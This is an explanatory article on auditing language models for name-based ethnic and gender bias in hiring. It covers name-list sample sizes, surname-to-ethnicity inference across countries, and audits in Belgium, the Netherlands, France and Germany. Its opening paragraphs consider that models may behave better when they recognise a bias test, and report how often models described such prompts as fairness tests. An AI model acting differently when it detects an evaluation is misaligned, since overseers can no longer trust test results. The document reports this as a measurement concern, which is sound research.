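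Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their earlier requests and asked what each one was for. When four identical applications differed only in the name, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did so only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality, and never for single applications.

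A multiple-choice version of the question gave much higher figures. Models chose "a test of fairness" for 70% of the rankings with applications of varying quality, but also for 74% of similar rankings in which race didn't vary, so the option probably suggested the answer. Judging by the answers models gave without options, it is unlikely that they rated the groups alike because they had detected the test, though they may detect more than they report.

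### How many names are enough?

An auditor who tests five Black names and five White names wants to learn about Black and White applicants in general. The names are a sample, and a different five might have given a different gap. Suppose that a model's average score varies from name to name within a group with a standard deviation of s. The average over k names then has a variance of s²/k. The gap is the difference between two such averages, so the variances add up:

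name-related error of the gap = √(2s²/k)

The table uses s = 0.1 points on a five-point scale, only as an illustration. The last column is 2.8 times the error, which is roughly how large a true gap must be for an audit to detect it 80% of the time.

| Names per group | Name-related error | Gap the audit would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.13 |
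| 20 | 0.032 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.06 |

With five names per group, an audit would usually miss a gap of 0.09 points, the size of Lukk's rating gap. It would need about 20 names per group to detect one that small. The figures for one and five names are too optimistic because an auditor also has to estimate s from the names, which is unreliable with five and impossible with one.

Collecting more ratings per name doesn't solve this. Suppose the auditor collects 10,000 ratings for each of five names per group, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1. An analysis that treats all 50,000 ratings per group as independent will give an error of about 0.006, a tenth of the error that comes from the names alone. The result will look extremely precise but may reverse with a new list of names. The analysis should allow for differences between names, as Vohra and Ravikiran's did, or at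 least compare averages per name.

How much results truly vary from name to name depends on the task. Vohra and Ravikiran estimated the standard deviation between names at only 0.004 standard deviations of the outcome, so even five names per group were plenty. In Seshadri and colleagues' rankings, exchanging names within a group mattered about as much as exchanging them between groups, so a short list would have been a serious problem. A small pilot with about twenty names from one group would give an auditor a rough value of s before the main experiment.

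Counting full names can overstate how many independent names an audit uses. Bone and colleagues argue that a confounding association is unlikely because they had about 500 names for each race and gender group. But they made each group's names by combining 19 first names with 26 surnames. If the effects of first names and surnames each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the gap between two such groups is √(2 × (0.01/19 + 0.01/26)), or about 0.043. With 494 full names per group that shared no first names or surnames, it would be about 0.009.

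The surname part of the error is even larger in Nghiem and colleagues' experiment, which used 40 first names for each combination of race and gender but only one surname per race. With s at 0.1, the surname alone contributes an error of 0.141, and adding first names won't reduce it.

The formula also assumes that the names are a random sample of the names the auditor cares about, which lists of highly distinctive names are not. If a third of the White surnames are Amish, a longer list chosen by the same rule will probably have the same slant, so adding names will make the estimate more precise without correcting the slant.

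### Leaving out one name at a time

An auditor can check whether one unusual name is behind a result by removing each name in turn and recalculating the gap between the groups' average scores. Suppose five names in one group have average scores of 70, 71, 70, 69 and 80, and the other group averages 70. The gap is 2 points. Removing the name that scored 80 reduces the gap to zero, while removing any other name increases it to at least 2.25. In this case, the auditor should report that the result depends on a single name.

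*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) included this check in a benchmark covering hiring, lending and triage. Vohra and Ravikiran later took their profiles from this benchmark. Four models made 7,909 decisions on profiles that each appeared under six names, one from each combination of three racial groups and two genders. Each combination had five names to draw from. For every profile, the researchers calculated the spread, the highest of the six scores minus the lowest.

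In an early draft, they compared this spread with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this for substantial bias. They later realized that six random numbers tend to spread further than two. With normally distributed noise and no bias, the spread among six averages 2.25 times the difference between two, which explains nearly all of what they had found. The same caution applies to An and colleagues' gaps between the best and worst of six groups, since chance alone would produce some gap.

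Morla and colleagues then tested whether the same groups tended to score lower across profiles. After correction for multiple tests, they found such a pattern in four of 34 comparisons, all in hiring. In all four, White men's names had the lowest average, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. This agrees with the advantage for Black names in Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings, though both effects are tiny.

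Leaving out each of the 30 first names in turn changed the average spread in hiring by at most 3.29 points. That largest change came from removing Allison Schroeder when Anthropic's Haiku model reasoned step by step before answering. In lending and triage, the largest change was 0.42 points. Morla and colleagues conclude that no single name accounts for the result.

That is too generous, because lending and triage scores run only from 1 to 5 and the average spread there was never much above 1, so a change of 0.42 is larger than it looks beside 3.29. The check also measures how much a name affects the spread, not whether White men still come last, which is the interesting finding. And each profile had only one name per group, so with twelve profiles and five names, a typical name appeared on two or three profiles. Removing a name also removes those scores, so the check can't show whether the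 name or the profile made the difference. Giving every profile every name, as Vohra and Ravikiran did for single applications, avoids this.

A second check is more convincing. Ten volunteers had rated how easy the names were to pronounce, and Geoffrey Schroeder was the hardest, so awkward names might have contributed to the low scores for White men. When Morla and colleagues removed both applicants called Schroeder, White men still came last in three of the four comparisons, and the effect grew in two. But the researchers acknowledge that with five names per group, they can't separate the effect of a name from the effect of a group.

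Leaving out one name at a time also can't reveal the effect of a trait that several names share. Three of the benchmark's five White surnames are Irish (Walsh, Sullivan and O'Brien), and the other two are Baker and Schroeder. Whichever one the auditor removes, at least half of the remaining surnames are Irish, so a reaction to Irish names would look like a stable reaction to White applicants. To distinguish the two, the auditor would have to remove all three Irish surnames at once or repeat the audit with White surnames of a different origin.

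## Why does a US surname list not fit other countries?

The racial makeup of people with the same surname varies from place to place, even within the United States. *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies* (Crabtree and Chykina, 2018) showed that a person's probability of belonging to a racial group depends on both their surname and who else lives in their area, and that the area matters more for some surnames than for others. The census table gives only the national average.

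### The surname Lee in two counties

Researchers who estimate ethnicity from records allow for this by adding the person's address. The standard formula, in *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023), is:

P(group | surname, place) = [P(group | surname) × P(place | group)] ÷ [the sum of the same expression over all groups]

Here P(place | group) is the proportion of a group's members who live in that place. With only two groups, it is easier to work with odds:

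odds that a bearer belongs to the group = (how many times as common the surname is inside the group as outside it) × (group's local population ÷ everyone else's local population)

About 42% of Americans named Lee are Asian, compared with about 6% of all Americans. Dividing the odds of 42 to 58 by the odds of 6 to 94 gives 11.3, so Asian Americans are about 11 times as likely as other Americans to be named Lee. For Nguyen, 96% of whose bearers are Asian, the same calculation gives about 376. The table applies these ratios to two counties in Washington State, King County, which includes Seattle, and Spokane County, in the east of the state.

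| | Spokane County | King County |
|---|---|---|
| Asian share of the population | 2% | 20% |
| Probability that a Lee is Asian | 19% | 74% |
| Probability that a Nguyen is Asian | 88% | 99% |

According to *all the little decisions we have to make* (2025), software that applies the full formula to census data gives a 27% chance that a Lee in Spokane is Asian and a 75% chance in Seattle. The short calculation gives a different figure for Spokane, probably mostly because of rounding, since it gives 26% if the county is 3% Asian instead of 2%. Assuming that a Lee is Asian will therefore usually be right in Seattle but wrong in Spokane.

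The standard method, usually abbreviated BISG, assumes that people in the same group have the same mix of surnames wherever they live. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) gives the counterexample of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, and Manhattan, across the river, where an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese. When Greengard and Gelman tested the assumption on Florida's voter records, the method underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties. Their correction uses voter lists to measure how common each surname is in each county. It lowers the probability that a Lee is Asian to 11% in Spokane County and 52% in King County. Part of that drop may occur because the correction relies on registered voters, and many Asian immigrants can't vote.

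The neighborhood matters too. *STRATA* (2025) cites research in which the standard method put 15.1% of Florida voters in the wrong group and often misclassified minority residents of wealthy neighborhoods as White.

Crabtree and Chykina warn that this limits what auditors can conclude from comparing places. If an audit finds a smaller penalty for applicants named Lee in Spokane than in Seattle, employers in Spokane may be less prejudiced, or they may be less likely to think the applicant is Asian. The researchers advise choosing surnames that signal the same group everywhere, as Nguyen very nearly does in these two counties. Crabtree's *names_probabilities* documents a function for checking surnames against county populations.

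These probabilities still describe the people who have the names, and Crabtree and Chykina call the link to what readers perceive only plausible. An employer in Spokane may picture an Asian applicant anyway when reading the name Lee. A language model may have learned a national or worldwide association with Lee and ignore the address on the résumé. An auditor can check for this by changing the address and asking the model again.

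### Groups that the US table merges or leaves out

An auditor in another country can't solve the problem by putting local population figures into the formula, because the groups themselves are different. Kandt and Longley (2018), in *Ethnicity estimation using family naming practices*, used the 2011 census of England and Wales, which separates groups that the US surname table combines:

| US category | Groups in the census of England and Wales |
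|---|---|
| Asian | Indian 1,328,400; Pakistani 1,047,900; Bangladeshi 403,800; Chinese 349,100; other Asian 686,100 |
| Black | African 884,900; Caribbean 532,000 |
| White | British 41,764,000; Irish 484,300; other White 2,242,200 |

Nghiem and colleagues used the surname Yang for Asian applicants. In an audit in England, Yang would mainly represent Chinese people, who are about 9% of the people in the first row. British employers usually mean South Asians when they say "Asian", so the audit would miss the groups they have in mind.

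In Belgium, the US categories would hide most of the differences that matter. Martiniello and Verhaeghe (2022) explain in *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* that European researchers usually compare people by country of origin. Their own study covers names from four of the largest minority groups in Belgium: Moroccans, Turks, Poles and Congolese. The 2020 US census would have counted the first three groups as White, like the Belgian majority.

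A US surname list sometimes has no column for the relevant group in another country. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) notes that names in South India often indicate caste. According to *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023), parents in the Indonesian district of Indramayu choose between Javanese, Indonesian and Arabic names, and the choice is a strong sign of how religious they are. Researchers there built their own model to estimate religiosity from names, but it would be useless in most other places.

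A group can also be a minority in the United States and the majority elsewhere. Garcia works as a signal in an American audit because most people with the name belong to a minority, but in Mexico nearly everyone would count as Hispanic. Brazil's census uses different categories. In 2022, 45.3% of Brazilians described themselves as *parda* (brown or mixed), 43.5% as white and 10.2% as black, according to the news outlet Brasil de Fato. An auditor in Brazil would probably want to compare these groups, but the country's official name statistics don't show which surnames signal them. *A country of Marias, Josés, Silvas and Santos* (Davim, 2025) lists breakdowns by sex, place and period of birth, but none by color.

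### Names that don't work like American surnames

Even after choosing the right groups, an auditor may find that surnames can't distinguish them. The American method depends on having thousands of surnames to choose from. In South Korea, 21.5% of the population had the surname Kim in 2015, 14.7% had Lee and 8.4% had Park, so three surnames covered almost 45% of the country. The ten most common surnames among White Americans cover only 4.4% of them. An auditor in Seoul would need another way to signal an applicant's region or social class.

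Brazil has more than 200,000 surnames, but a few are extremely common. 16.76% of the population has the surname Silva, as do more than a third of people in the states of Alagoas and Pernambuco. In Sergipe, 43.38% of people have the surname Santos. Many Brazilians have more than one surname, and the statistics office counted all of them, whatever their order. The percentages for all surnames add up to more than 100%, so an auditor can't use them in a formula that assumes one surname per person. The auditor also has to decide how many surnames to put on a résumé and in what order, since a single one may look odd to a Brazilian reader.

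In Iceland, many people have no family surname. A woman called Gunnarsdóttir is the daughter of a man called Gunnar, and her brother is Gunnarsson. The name changes with every generation, so it reveals much less about where the family came from. An audit there also can't give men and women the same surname, as Kline, Rose and Walters did in the United States. Many Polish surnames also differ by sex, so Jan Kowalski's sister is Kowalska. Some people, such as Indonesia's former president Suharto, have only one name and don't fit a form that asks for a first name and a surname. Gautam and colleagues mention the Chuukese people of Micronesia, who traditionally give each child a unique name, so a table of common names wouldn't help there.

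Names also lose information when people write them in another script. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of 张伟, a man's name, and 张薇, a woman's, which both become Zhang Wei in Latin letters. A popular tool that guesses gender from first names was wrong for 43% of the Chinese women in their sample and 13% of the Chinese men. An auditor who uses Zhang Wei as a woman's name on an English résumé can't signal her gender with it, although the Chinese original would.

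Transliteration can also give one surname several spellings, or different surnames the same spelling. The Korean surname 이 is usually written Lee in Latin letters, but sometimes Yi or Rhee. Lee is also an English surname and a common spelling of a Chinese one, so it is an ambiguous sign of ethnicity in the United States, whereas in South Korea it is one of the most common surnames in the ethnic majority.

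Polish surnames can also indicate different groups in different countries. Kowalski is a majority name in Poland. The US census table counts its bearers as White, so the name could stand for the majority in an American audit. In Belgium it belongs to a migrant minority, and when Martiniello and Verhaeghe showed people Polish names, only 1.5% of the answers were "Belgian". Replacing only the surnames on an American list is not enough, because the gender associated with a first name can also differ between countries. Andrea and Nicola are usually men's names in Italy and women's names in Germany.

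### How often name classifiers are wrong

An auditor without a good census table might use one of the many classifiers, which are programs that estimate ethnicity from a name. Most researchers report only a classifier's overall accuracy, which hides large differences in accuracy between groups.

Lockhart and colleagues tested four such tools on people who had stated their own ethnicity. They emailed everyone they could identify as an author in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 people, or 14%, answered. The least accurate tool was right for 47% of them and the most accurate for 86%. The scoring was generous, since a prediction counted as correct if any part of it matched what the person had said.

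The most accurate tool misclassified between 55% and 80% of the scholars who were Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern or North African, but less than 10% of those who were White, Chinese, Vietnamese or Korean. Better software can't fix most of these errors, because many Black and Filipino people have names that are also common in other groups.

The tools also recognized some members of a group more often than others. Accuracy varied with the education of a scholar's parents, in opposite directions for Black and Indian scholars, though Lockhart and colleagues contradict themselves about which group showed which pattern. Researchers therefore can't correct a classifier's results by assuming that it is equally likely to misclassify every member of a group.

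All these figures use US categories, although many of the authors worked elsewhere. Nearly 6% of respondents wrote in their own description instead of choosing a category, and the analysis leaves them out.

Kandt and Longley tested Onomap, a classifier made for Britain that sorts names into 185 cultural groups according to which first names and surnames occur together. They had the Office for National Statistics run it on census records for about 51 million people in England and Wales and compare the results with the ethnicity people had reported. Accuracy ranged from about 50% for the youngest people to 80% for the oldest. Children of immigrants may have names typical of Britain, and children of mixed couples may have a surname from only one side of the family. The lower accuracy for young people matters for hiring because entry-level applicants are young.

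Onomap also labeled 22% of surnames "other White", but only 4% of surnames clearly belonged to people who described themselves that way. Many families with Italian or Polish surnames have probably been in Britain long enough to call themselves White British. An employer might still take them for foreigners, so a classifier's label could match how others see them even if it doesn't match how they describe themselves.

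Names were almost no help in identifying Black Caribbeans in Britain. Kandt and Longley grouped first names by the ethnicity of their bearers, and none of the groups belonged mainly to Black Caribbeans. Surnames didn't single them out either. American auditors can rely on first names like Latoya when surnames fail, but auditors in Britain have no obvious equivalent for Black Caribbean applicants. A surname such as Okafor signals a Black African applicant, so an audit that uses only African names leaves out more than half a million Black Caribbeans. Kandt and Longley think particular combinations of first name and surname might work better. Otherwise, the auditor needs a different cue, such as membership of a Caribbean community association.

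### Is it legitimate to infer ethnicity from names?

Gautam and colleagues consider it unacceptable to draw conclusions about real people's identity from their names alone. They argue that researchers can't know how often they are wrong without asking the people concerned, and that an error rate measured in one population doesn't carry over to another. An auditor can learn little about people in India, for instance, from the error rates for Lockhart's social scientists. Leaving out ambiguous names doesn't help, because it changes who is in the data. The errors also fall mainly on people society already tends to overlook or misjudge.

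They also criticize researchers for applying US racial categories in places where these make no sense. They think researchers should change their methods to account for other countries, rather than just mention the rest of the world as a limitation at the end of a paper.

Auditors can reply that they don't need to know anyone's identity, because applicants like Lakisha Washington are invented. The name only has to make the reader think of a Black woman, since discrimination by an employer or a model depends on perceived identity. Lockhart and colleagues accept this argument. One of their five principles for using names is that the method should match the mechanism under study, and they consider names suitable for studying how others classify people. Their example is a study of whether academic journals treat authors with East Asian names differently from authors with British ones.

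Gautam and colleagues mostly agree. They accept research on what people perceive from names and on what models associate with them, but they call experiments with imaginary people only "marginally acceptable" because such experiments can reinforce the idea that names reveal who someone is. An audit that lets 26 surnames stand for all Black Americans risks this, though the risk seems small compared with the value of finding out whether a hiring system discriminates.

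The reply works only for invented applicants. If an auditor uses a classifier to guess the ethnicity of a company's real applicants and then compares their scores, the objection applies in full. The classifier would put many Black applicants in the White group, and those it classified correctly wouldn't be typical of Black applicants.

An auditor who argues that only the perception of a surname matters also has to measure that perception. A high group share in a census table is not enough, and neither is a survey of Americans if the employer is Belgian. Many auditors who use a borrowed list abroad check neither census shares nor perception, so they can't claim that perception is all they need.

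### Building a local list

Researchers should first use local evidence to choose which group to study. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) chose Turkish names for *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, a study of résumés that language models write in German. People with Turkish roots are one of the largest groups of migrant origin in Germany, and earlier experiments had found that employers discriminate against them.

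The next step is to find name data, preferably from a census or population register. Leininger and colleagues took common surnames from German and Turkish frequency lists. Their invented applicants were 40 years old, so they chose first names common among people born in 1985. They used ten names for each combination of gender and origin. They gave one man and one woman in each group the same surname, which is possible because German and Turkish surnames don't have masculine and feminine forms.

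Few countries publish surnames by ethnicity as the United States does. Belgium doesn't, so Martiniello and Verhaeghe took the Belgian names from official lists of the most common first names and surnames, and asked people from each minority to check the minority names.

An auditor can sometimes estimate the group share without such a table. Suppose 1% of people in the country of origin have a certain surname, and 500,000 people with roots there live in the country of the audit. If their surnames are typical of the country of origin, about 5,000 of them have this one. If the national register lists 5,500 people with the surname, the surname's group share is about 91%.

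The estimate's weak point is its assumption that migrants' surnames are typical of their home country, since migrants often come from particular regions. In a community that came mostly from Pernambuco, about 34% of people would have the surname Silva, twice the Brazilian average, and the estimate would be far too low. Repeating the calculation for the city where the job is would also help account for the local differences that Crabtree and Chykina describe.

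Minority surnames are often rare as well as foreign, and a model might react to the rarity. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) controls for this in a study of Chilean surnames that signal social class. Its list has ten surnames associated with the elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones with no particular status. If a model treats the elite surnames differently from the common ones, the rare ones show whether it would treat any unusual name that way. In an audit of ethnic bias, the equivalent control would be a set of rare surnames from the majority.

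### Testing the names on local people

Martiniello and Verhaeghe found that a local list can signal much less than the auditor intended. They tested 180 names on 990 people of Belgian origin in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, with each respondent rating ten names. The table covers names whose two parts come from the same country.

| Origin of the name | Not taken for Belgian | Country identified | Seen as religious | Seen as lower class |
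|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 98.9% | 34.0% | 45.8% | 22.9% |
| Turkish | 98.7% | 34.5% | 40.6% | 19.2% |
| Congolese | 98.6% | 11.4% | 35.2% | 17.8% |
| Polish | 98.5% | 35.0% | 31.1% | 11.9% |
| Belgian | 20.5% | not applicable | 11.5% | 3.4% |

The first column slightly overstates respondents' accuracy, because "don't know" counted as a correct answer for the minority names. The second slightly understates it, because some respondents were unsure whether Turkey is in Europe and answered in the wrong place. Even so, people clearly noticed that a name was foreign but usually couldn't tell where it came from.

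An audit that used these names to test Belgian landlords could therefore measure discrimination against people with foreign names. But if applicants with Moroccan names did worse than those with Congolese names, it would be hard to show that landlords had distinguished between the two groups. Martiniello and Verhaeghe advise caution with such comparisons. A later study, *Different names, different discrimination?*, uses the ratings for 60 of the names to examine how perceptions might explain discrimination in renting.

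The names also signaled religion and class, although about 40% of respondents answered "don't know" to those questions. Pairing a Belgian first name with a Moroccan surname lowered the share who saw the person as religious from 45.8% to 31.3%, and the share who saw them as lower class from 22.9% to 12.5%. Nearly everyone still noticed that the name wasn't simply Belgian, but the share who identified the country fell from 34.0% to 21.3%. An auditor who uses such a name can therefore signal foreign origin with less suggestion of religion or class, but fewer people will recognize the origin as Moroccan.

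Respondents also had trouble telling gender from the Turkish names. They correctly guessed the gender of 93.8% of the Belgian names but only 62.5% of the Turkish ones, and only 13.2% recognized Sevgi Gül as a woman's name. An auditor comparing Turkish men and women in Belgium would have to indicate gender in some way other than the name.

All the respondents belonged to the majority. That suits an audit of employers who mostly belong to it too, but an employer with Moroccan parents would surely recognize more of the Moroccan names.

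### Testing the names on the model

A language model should be tested separately, because it may distinguish between names that local people can't tell apart. Its training data probably contains far more Turkish and Moroccan names than the average person in Flanders has seen. If the model can tell Turkish names from Moroccan ones, an audit of it can compare the two groups, even though an audit of Belgian landlords can't.

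Whether the list seems to work can depend on how the test is worded. Abdullah X asked eight models what kind of school or university a person with a given Chilean surname had probably attended. In one version, the model had to divide 100 points among higher- and lower-status answers. All eight gave the higher-status answers more points for the elite surnames than for the rare ones, so they weren't just treating any unusual name as upper-class.

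In the other version, the model could answer that a surname didn't give enough information. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max gave that answer every time. An auditor who had asked only this question might have concluded that half of the models associated nothing with the surnames.

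## What do audits find with minority and migrant names outside the US?

Employers outside the United States also prefer majority names, but how strongly varies by country. Quillian, Heath and colleagues (2019), in *Do Some Countries Discriminate More than Others?*, combined 97 field experiments on hiring from nine countries in Europe and North America, with about 200,000 job applications in all. Most were correspondence audits, and in the others trained testers applied in person. The researchers expressed each result as a ratio:

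discrimination ratio = callback rate of White native applicants ÷ callback rate of minority applicants

A ratio of 1.5, as in Boston and Chicago, means majority applicants get 50% more callbacks. The averages in the table are for Middle Eastern and North African applicants, including Turks.

| Country | Experiments | Discrimination ratio |
|---|---|---|
| France | 16 | 1.78 |
| Sweden | 7 | 1.65 |
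| Belgium | 3 | 1.49 |
| Netherlands | 8 | 1.36 |
| Germany (Turkish applicants only) | 5 | 1.24 |

The direction of the finding transfers well to other countries, but its size doesn't. Quillian and colleagues examined 26 combinations of country and minority group, and the ratio was above 1 for all but White immigrants in the Netherlands. After adjusting for differences between the experiments, such as the applicants' education, they found that France's ratio was 43% higher than that of the United States. Sweden's was about 30% higher, though with less certainty, and they couldn't reliably distinguish the other six countries from the United States.

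Results also vary widely within a country. The average ratio in American experiments with Black applicants is 1.36, but given the variation between experiments that Quillian and colleagues estimate, the true ratio in any one of them could easily be anywhere from 0.9 to 2. A single audit in a new country is therefore weak evidence of how that country compares with others.

Quillian and colleagues suggest that Germany's ratio may be low because German applicants send school transcripts and apprenticeship reports with their first application, so employers have less to guess from a name. If so, an auditor who gives a model short American-style résumés for German jobs may find a larger gap than real German applicants face.

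Employers in Paris and Berlin can use the same language model, and there is no particular reason to expect its gap between names to match the national figures for human employers. The human figures also stay current longer. Northwestern Now's *Hiring discrimination: the problem that won't go away* (2023) reports a later study by Quillian and John Lee that found discrimination stayed fairly constant over several decades in six countries. Gao and colleagues report that the gap between Black and White names in language models changed direction within about a year.

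### ChatGPT and Flemish vacancies

Lippens (2024), in *Computer says 'no'*, audited ChatGPT with 1,920 real vacancies, in 23 occupations, from the Flemish public employment service. For each vacancy he created 18 candidate profiles, a man and a woman for each of nine kinds of name. All the candidates were Belgian citizens, and those for the same vacancy had identical qualifications. In June 2023 he sent the 34,560 applications to GPT-3.5 one at a time, in Dutch, and asked it to rate from 1 to 100 how likely it would be to invite the candidate to an interview.

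The majority candidates had Dutch names, as most people in Flanders do. The Turkish, Central African and Eastern European names came from Martiniello and Verhaeghe's Belgian study, so the Central African names are Congolese and the Eastern European ones are Polish. For the Asian, Hispanic, Black American and White American candidates, Lippens took names from lists made for experiments in the United States.

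Candidates with Dutch names scored 67.6 on average, and every other group scored significantly lower. The table gives each group's penalty. It also converts the scores into invitation ratios like those of Quillian and colleagues, assuming an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 75. The last column gives the ratios from recent audits of Belgian employers that Lippens cites.

| Names | Points below Dutch names | Ratio at a cut-off of 75 | Ratio among Belgian employers |
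|---|---|---|---|
| White American | 0.96 | 1.08 | |
| Arab | 1.41 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Central African | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 1.63 | 1.20 | |
| Turkish | 1.75 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| Black American | 1.84 | 1.19 | |
| Asian | 2.16 | 1.23 | |
| Eastern European | 2.42 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

Penalties of one to two and a half points on a scale of 100 can still affect who gets an interview. The model gave two thirds of all candidates a score of exactly 50 or 70, so a small difference in averages mostly means that candidates sometimes got 50 instead of 70 because of their names. At a cut-off of 60, 74.9% of the Dutch-named candidates would get an interview, compared with 69.2% of the others. At a cut-off of 75, the figures are 18.8% and 16.0%. The higher cut-off produces a smaller gap in percentage points (2.8 instead of 5.7) but a larger ratio (1.17 instead of 1.08), so an auditor should report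 both.

Lippens notes that employers worldwide discriminate most against Arabs, whereas the model penalized Eastern Europeans most. But in Belgium, Eastern Europeans also fared worst with employers. For Turkish names, the model's ratio is almost the same as the Belgian employers'. The ratios differ most for Central African names, which the model penalized although Belgian employers had treated Black and majority applicants alike. Lippens warns against comparing the two sets of ratios too closely, because the studies used different names.

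### What the borrowed American names measured

White American names represent the majority in an American audit, but they are foreign in Flanders, and the model marked them down by almost a point. Lippens attributes this to the language of the prompt, since a Dutch name fits a Dutch application better. Black American names scored a further 0.9 points lower, which he interprets as ethnic bias because both sets of names are equally out of place in Dutch.

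The same subtraction works for the other groups, although Lippens doesn't do it. Compared with White American names, the penalty is about 1.5 points for Eastern European names, 0.8 for Turkish and 0.5 for Arab. By the test Lippens uses for the two American groups, the Arab difference could be due to chance. An auditor who compared Arab names only with Dutch ones would have reported a clear bias against Arabs, when much of it may have been a preference for names that match the language. The comparison is imperfect because an American name might also suggest a well-paid expatriate.

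Lippens also reports that scores differed far more between names within a group than between groups. For example, among Central African men, Tanguy Mangala averaged 69.7 and Gaetan Bihsinga averaged 62.6. Judging by the test statistic, each name appeared about 65 times, so the group had about 30 names. If the model had treated all 30 identically, the highest and lowest averages would probably still have differed by six or seven points by chance, so the example is weak evidence that the model treated individual names differently. Lippens acknowledges that some names may have appeared too rarely to show true differences.

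The result for Turkish women is more reliable because it remained significant after he corrected for the number of comparisons. His estimates imply that the penalty for a Turkish name was about 0.9 points for men and about 2.6 for women. The model must therefore have distinguished many of the Turkish women's names from the men's, which Flemish respondents had trouble doing. An audit of Flemish employers using the same names might have missed this difference.

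The gap was also somewhat larger for jobs that required very good Dutch (1.9 points) than for those that required good Dutch (1.3 points), though this difference is small enough to be due to chance. The résumés listed the same language skills for everyone, so Lippens suspects that the model inferred weaker Dutch from a foreign name.

These results all come from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. When Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models on American names, it was the only one that favored White applicants. Nobody seems to have repeated Lippens's audit with a newer model, so it's unclear how a current one would treat a Polish or Turkish applicant in Flanders.

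### Newer models in the Netherlands and France

The closest work to a replication is a set of hiring prompts from the Netherlands, also in Dutch. *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs* (Burema, Schuth and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two smaller models, one of them built for Dutch. It signaled gender and country of origin with either an explicit description or a first name. The benchmark grew out of Burema's 2025 master's thesis, *Evaluating Dutch Social Bias in Large Language Models*, in which the model had to decide whether to hire the applicant.

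All four models showed some bias, but their results changed with the wording of the prompt, so an employer's prompt might not produce the same bias. The benchmark is public, so other researchers can run it on current models.

In France, where employers discriminate most, an audit found no average penalty for Arabic names. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate freelance software developers for projects, all invented and written in French. The model scored each pairing of 10,800 profiles and 16 project descriptions out of 10 for the probability of hiring. Each profile had a European man's, European woman's or Arabic man's first name, and no surname.

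An Arabic name changed the average score by 0.001 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Too little experience lowered a freelancer's score by 2.25 points, and having no track record on the platform lowered it by 1.19.

Some small differences cancelled out in the average. When a freelancer matched the project perfectly, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points. But a lack of experience lowered the score by 0.071 points less when the name was Arabic, so an inexperienced freelancer scored slightly higher with an Arabic name. A lack of reputation lowered the score by 0.068 points more when the name was Arabic. Törnberg found a similarly mixed pattern with Arab names from American voter files. Of his 19 models, 17 tended to rate people with these names as more intelligent, but all 19 tended to rate them as less compliant. Few of these differences were significant in any one model.

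Effects of a few hundredths of a point would rarely change who gets a project, unless the employer is choosing between near-identical candidates. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore also had the model rank three freelancers at a time, and found that names and education carried more weight than in the individual ratings. They report the size of the weights but not their direction, so the ranking could have favored or penalized Arabic names. In a second test, with web content writers instead of developers, Arabic names had a slight advantage and women's names had a clear disadvantage.

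The researchers work for Malt, the freelance marketplace that uses this model and whose profiles they imitated. They have an interest in a reassuring result, though they report the unflattering details. The bigger limitation is that they tested one model and mainly one occupation. All of these freelancers had a degree, and Quillian and colleagues found less discrimination in jobs that require one.

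The Flemish and French audits used different models, languages, names and tasks, so their results don't establish that models have become fairer since 2023, or that they treat migrant names better in France than in Belgium. To find out whether the country matters, an auditor would have to give one model the same names with vacancies from several countries. Polish names would suit such a test. If a model penalized Kowalski for jobs in Antwerp but not in Warsaw, the penalty would come from the name being foreign, rather than from anything else about it.

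### What a name leaves behind in a German résumé

Leininger and colleagues, who compiled the list of German and Turkish names for 40-year-old applicants, tested whether a model writes a different résumé for someone called Yılmaz than for someone called Müller, and whether the difference remains after the name is removed. Their study doesn't involve a hiring decision.

The researchers combined 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with each of the 40 names and had several models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, write a résumé for each combination. They then deleted the names and contact details and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones, so that *Beraterin* (a female consultant) became *Berater*. They trained a simple classifier to guess from the remaining words whether the original name was a man's or a woman's, and whether it was German or Turkish.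 Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender guessed correctly | Origin guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

The main clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a neutral term for a specialist, which all three models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o mini tended to use *Fachmann*, which the researchers had changed to the neutral *Fach-mann/-frau*, and Gemini tended to use *Profi*. Removing the name from a résumé therefore doesn't hide the applicant's gender if the model that wrote it was given the name.

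The results for origin are more reassuring, but they don't show that the Turkish names had no effect on the résumés. The classifier discards words that don't clearly improve its predictions, and for GPT-4o mini it kept fewer than two words on average. The word it kept most often was *Muttersprache* (mother tongue), because some résumés listed Turkish as the applicant's native language. The researchers had told the models to fill gaps in the profiles with realistic assumptions.

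A clue like this can matter a great deal to a few applicants without changing a classifier's overall accuracy much. Suppose 5% of the résumés for Turkish names mention Turkish as a mother tongue and the rest are indistinguishable from the German ones. A classifier that spots every mention will still be right only 52.5% of the time. But a recruiter would know those applicants' origin for certain, even with their names removed.

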